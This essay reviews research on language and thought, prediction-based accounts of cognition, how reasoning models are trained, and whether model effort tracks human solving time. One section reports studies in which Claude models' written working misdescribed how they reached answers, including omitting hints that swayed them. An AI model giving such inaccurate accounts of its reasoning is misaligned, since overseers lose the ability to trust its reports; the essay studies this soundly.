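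But both patients had learned to talk before their brain damage, so language might have helped them acquire the ability to reason. Fedorenko and colleagues point to deaf children whose parents can't sign, some of whom grow up for years with almost no language. These children can still learn mathematics and reason about chains of causes, but some of their reasoning develops late. Language therefore seems to help people learn to think, but it doesn't seem to be the only way they can learn.

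Watumull argues in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language creates thoughts, primarily so that people can communicate with themselves. He rejects the idea that it mainly communicates thoughts. Many people do talk to themselves silently, and some thoughts may be difficult to form in any other way. But people can use words in thinking as they use a pencil, to keep track of an intermediate result. Kean and colleagues suggest something like this, and add that numerals and diagrams can serve the same purpose.

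### Command of a language and its use in thought

People can also have good language skills but poor reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues cite Down syndrome and Williams syndrome, genetic conditions that often cause intellectual disability but leave basic command of words and grammar close to typical.

In 2024 Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues drew a related distinction between formal and functional competence in language models. Formal competence is knowing the rules and regular patterns of a language. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, a grasp of the situation and an understanding of other people. "Put the cake in the oven after you have eaten it" shows formal but not functional competence, because it is grammatical but impossible to follow. Capraro uses this distinction and adds that functional competence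 often needs more than next-word prediction, such as further training or links to other software.

The small BabyLM models fit this description, since they learned a lot of grammar but stayed close to chance on tests of world knowledge. The largest models now reason far better than the ones Mahowald's team had in mind, but much of that improvement came from the further training that the distinction suggests they would need. This doesn't show that they keep the two abilities separate as the brain does, because both kinds of training change the same layers.

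The distinction also limits what the match between brain recordings and language models can show. Most of those experiments recorded people listening or reading, and many focused on the language areas. Even a perfect match there would concern how people understand sentences and would leave out most of what the two people with aphasia could still do.

### Prediction without words

Barenholtz can accept most of this evidence. He thinks that human language is autoregressive, meaning that it produces each step from the steps before, as a language model produces tokens. He also thinks that this language system exists alongside a separate "animal" intelligence that perceives and feels. But the patients' abilities are a problem for this division, since most people wouldn't call inferring a rule about lists of numbers animal intelligence. He would have to put abstract logic on the animal side or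 add a third system.

A broader version of the idea is that all thinking is autoregressive, with inner states or images in place of words. Someone planning a route might imagine one street, then the street that usually follows, and so on. This version doesn't depend on language, so evidence from aphasia can't refute it.

As it stands, though, the claim is nearly empty. For any sequence of three events a, b and c, the laws of probability guarantee that

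P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b given a) × P(c given a and b)

Any sequence, whether of words, images or weather, can be described as if each step came from the ones before. A clock's next position, for example, follows from its last. To be informative about the brain, a claim that thinking works this way has to specify what the steps are and how the brain gets from one to the next.

A reader asked Barenholtz what the human equivalent of a token is. He had no answer, but he thought the details might not matter much, since language models work with many ways of splitting text. The lack of an answer matters more for inner images, because nobody can calculate the surprisal of a step without knowing what counts as a step.

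Once someone has defined the steps, two findings would support the claim. First, before each step, the brain should represent a range of possible next steps, each with a strength that matches how often it follows. Recordings from brain areas active in reasoning would be evidence of this if activity before a step matched that step better than it would in a system that can't predict. The podcast recordings have not met that standard for words. Second, a surprising step should change later expectations more than an expected one.

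A stronger test would be to change a step and see whether the rest of the thought follows from the altered version. A developer can edit a language model's earlier text, and the model will continue from the edit. Something similar can happen with people. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most of the time people didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. That fits an autoregressive account, but it could also mean only that people have a poor memory for faces they have just seen.

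Barenholtz argues that human language works by next-word prediction, mainly because such prediction is enough to produce language. But the different ways of adding 36 and 59 show that the same result can come from different mechanisms, so people could still use another one. He also cites garden-path sentences, which are poor evidence because ordinary language models greatly underestimate how much they slow readers down. He has said he is still trying to devise experiments that would settle the matter.

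*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) cites work by Hao and colleagues on a model that reasons without writing any words. The model feeds its own internal state, a list of numbers, back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would feed in a token. This process is autoregressive, but the model doesn't assign probabilities to possible next states, and no actual next state arrives for comparison. So evidence that a process is autoregressive is not necessarily evidence that it is prediction.

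### How models learn to write out their working

Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write out long working, which users may not see, before they answer. These are called reasoning models, although most leading language models now do this. The working helps because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, one pass through its layers. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to spread them over many tokens and read its own earlier results. Kempt and Lavie cite a proof that writing intermediate steps lets transformers solve problems they cannot solve in one step.

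The training often starts with worked solutions written by people, which the model learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning then uses problems with answers that a program can check, such as sums or code. In a simple version:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, which differ because the program draws tokens at random.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
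3. The algorithm subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward.
4. It changes the weights to make attempts with a positive result more probable and attempts with a negative result less probable.

For one weight w, the change from each attempt is

change in w = step × (reward − average reward) × ∂ log p / ∂w

where p is the probability that the model gave to the whole attempt. Suppose one attempt in four is correct. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempt counts with a factor of 0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25. If all four are correct, every factor is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

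Since −log p is the attempt's total surprisal, this is closely related to pretraining, which also changes the weights to make a text less surprising. But pretraining uses text written by people and counts every passage equally, while here the model wrote the text and the result determines whether it becomes more or less likely. The model still outputs one token at a time, but it is now trained to get the answer right rather than to predict human writing accurately.

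A language model can learn how long its working should be without being taught. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning without worked solutions, wrote longer and longer answers as training went on, although the rewards did not depend on length.

### Tokens and seconds

Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) asked whether the problems that need the most working from a model are also the ones that take people longest. They gave people and models seven kinds of problem. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that they counted the tokens in the model's working because its speed in seconds would depend mostly on the hardware. One kind was ARC, in which the solver infers how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the change to a new grid. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*,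 list the others:

| Kind of problem | Number of problems | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Sums, in figures or in words (two kinds) | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Drawing conclusions from chains of relations | 84 | 310 |
| Judging causes in short stories | 144 | 58 |

Within each kind of problem, the correlation between the length of DeepSeek-R1's working and people's solving times averaged 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times. Across the seven kinds, the correlation was 0.97, with sums taking the least effort and ARC grid puzzles the most. But the higher figure rests on only seven points, and almost any solver would find a short sum easier than a grid puzzle.

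Arthur repeated the comparison with 120 people and 160 problems about the best explanation of a short story. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. Solvers choose whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The correct answer is the phone. The form of these problems doesn't show how hard they are, so a model can't simply write more for types that look hard. After removing the effect of problem length, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. A model without this training, told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20. This was not significantly lower than the 0.33 of the most similar reasoning model, so the match may not depend on reinforcement learning.

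Averaging many attempts at a higher temperature raised one model's figure from 0.41 to 0.55, possibly because the length of a single attempt can vary by chance, as a single person's time can.

People and models also tended to get the same problems wrong. People got 82.5 per cent right on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8 per cent on the ones it got wrong, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models are reasoning and have not memorised the answers. The pattern may also arise because some official answers are doubtful. If most people reject such an answer, a model that also rejects it may have reasoned differently from them, or may be right.

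### Does the match mean anything?

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that the length of a model's working might have nothing to do with solving the problem. They varied how much working one model wrote, and in one condition removed it. This hardly affected the model's accuracy on five of six tasks. On 12 sums, the model also wrote about as much for single-digit numbers as for double-digit ones, while people took longer on the double-digit sums. They suggested that models have learned to write longer answers to harder problems because harder problems had longer answers in their training examples.

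Hu and Wang partly agree. In their tests, the setting meant to control a model's effort mostly acted as an upper limit and barely changed the length of the working, so it is not surprising that accuracy stayed the same. This doesn't explain why removing the working made so little difference. But on a larger set of sums, the models produced more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. The larger of the two models, like people, needed significantly more effort when a sum written in figures involved carrying, but not when the same kind of sum was written in words.

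They also report evidence against the idea that models copy the length of their examples. Models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning matched human times much less well than that model did, with an average correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.64. If copying produced the match, the imitators should have kept more of it. However, imitators are often smaller models, which may account for some of the drop.

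Even a reliable match between human and model effort can come from the problems themselves. A person and a program adding up figures will both take longer over a longer column. Marin Dujmović made this objection with the example of a bird and a car, whose behaviour could be correlated although they move in different ways. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which compares human decision times with models' effort on content moderation, also accepts that systems can differ internally and still spread their effort in similar ways. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues have since defended the match as a fact about how much effort a problem deserves, not about the steps, which places their claim at Marr's top level.

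*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 problems about invented words. One model, o4-mini, wrote more on the problems that took people longer, but the results don't support a general match between models and people. Judgements about invented words probably depend on a quick sense of how the words sound and look, with few steps to count. If so, the correlation holds where any solver has to work through steps, which makes it less informative about the solver.

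### Explaining one's own reasoning

A model's written working can misrepresent how it reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, for example, described carrying the 1, but the model had added them in another way. In another 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the answer of the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its working mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

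MIT News also reports that a model's written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. De Varda concludes that the real computation probably happens in an abstract, non-linguistic form, as it does in people. If so, a model's written reasoning doesn't show that it thinks in words, just as muttering doesn't show that a person does.

People misreport their reasoning too. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent of shoppers chose the pair furthest to the right, and 12 per cent chose the pair furthest to the left. They explained their choices by the knit or feel of the material, and nobody mentioned position. When the experimenters asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all denied it.

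Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such experiments infer a plausible cause for their behaviour from common beliefs about why people do things, rather than observing the actual cause. In several experiments, outsiders who only heard a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. Anthropic gives a similar account of why Claude falsely describes how it does addition. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people report more accurately when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. Even then, their reports may leave out much of their thinking.

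So people and models can both give a standard explanation for something they did in another way. This similarity is in their explanations, and the hidden processes could be entirely different. It also weakens the common argument that people differ from models because they can tell from their own experience that they don't merely predict the next word. If people can't tell that the position of a stocking affected their choice, their impression of how they produce sentences is poor evidence either way.

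### What the mathematical proofs settle

Some critics argue that a system built on prediction can't reason at all. Kempt and Lavie discuss one version of this argument, which they trace to Felin and Holweg (2024). According to this version, language models have no experience of the world, so they form no expectations about causes and can't strictly deduce anything.

*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) presents a proof by OpenAI's models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and the next day it was written in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. A proof in Lean is strict deduction. The models can't have recited it, because nobody had proved the conjecture before.

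This refutes the claim that systems built on prediction can't reason, at least if reasoning means reaching new conclusions by valid steps. Searle could still say, as he did of the man in the Chinese room, that the system understands none of it, but that is a different claim. The proof doesn't show that predicting text is enough for reasoning, since reinforcement learning trains such models on whether their answers are correct. Kempt and Lavie sensibly count a model's simulated reasoning as reasoning, but of a different kind from human reasoning.

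The proof can't show whether it really is different. Lean checks the steps, not how the author found them, and mathematicians leave most of their failed attempts out of their papers. A better comparison would need a record of the false starts from both the models and people working on the same problem. The people would have to record theirs as they worked, because their memories of how the idea came to them would be unreliable in the same way as the explanations that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave.
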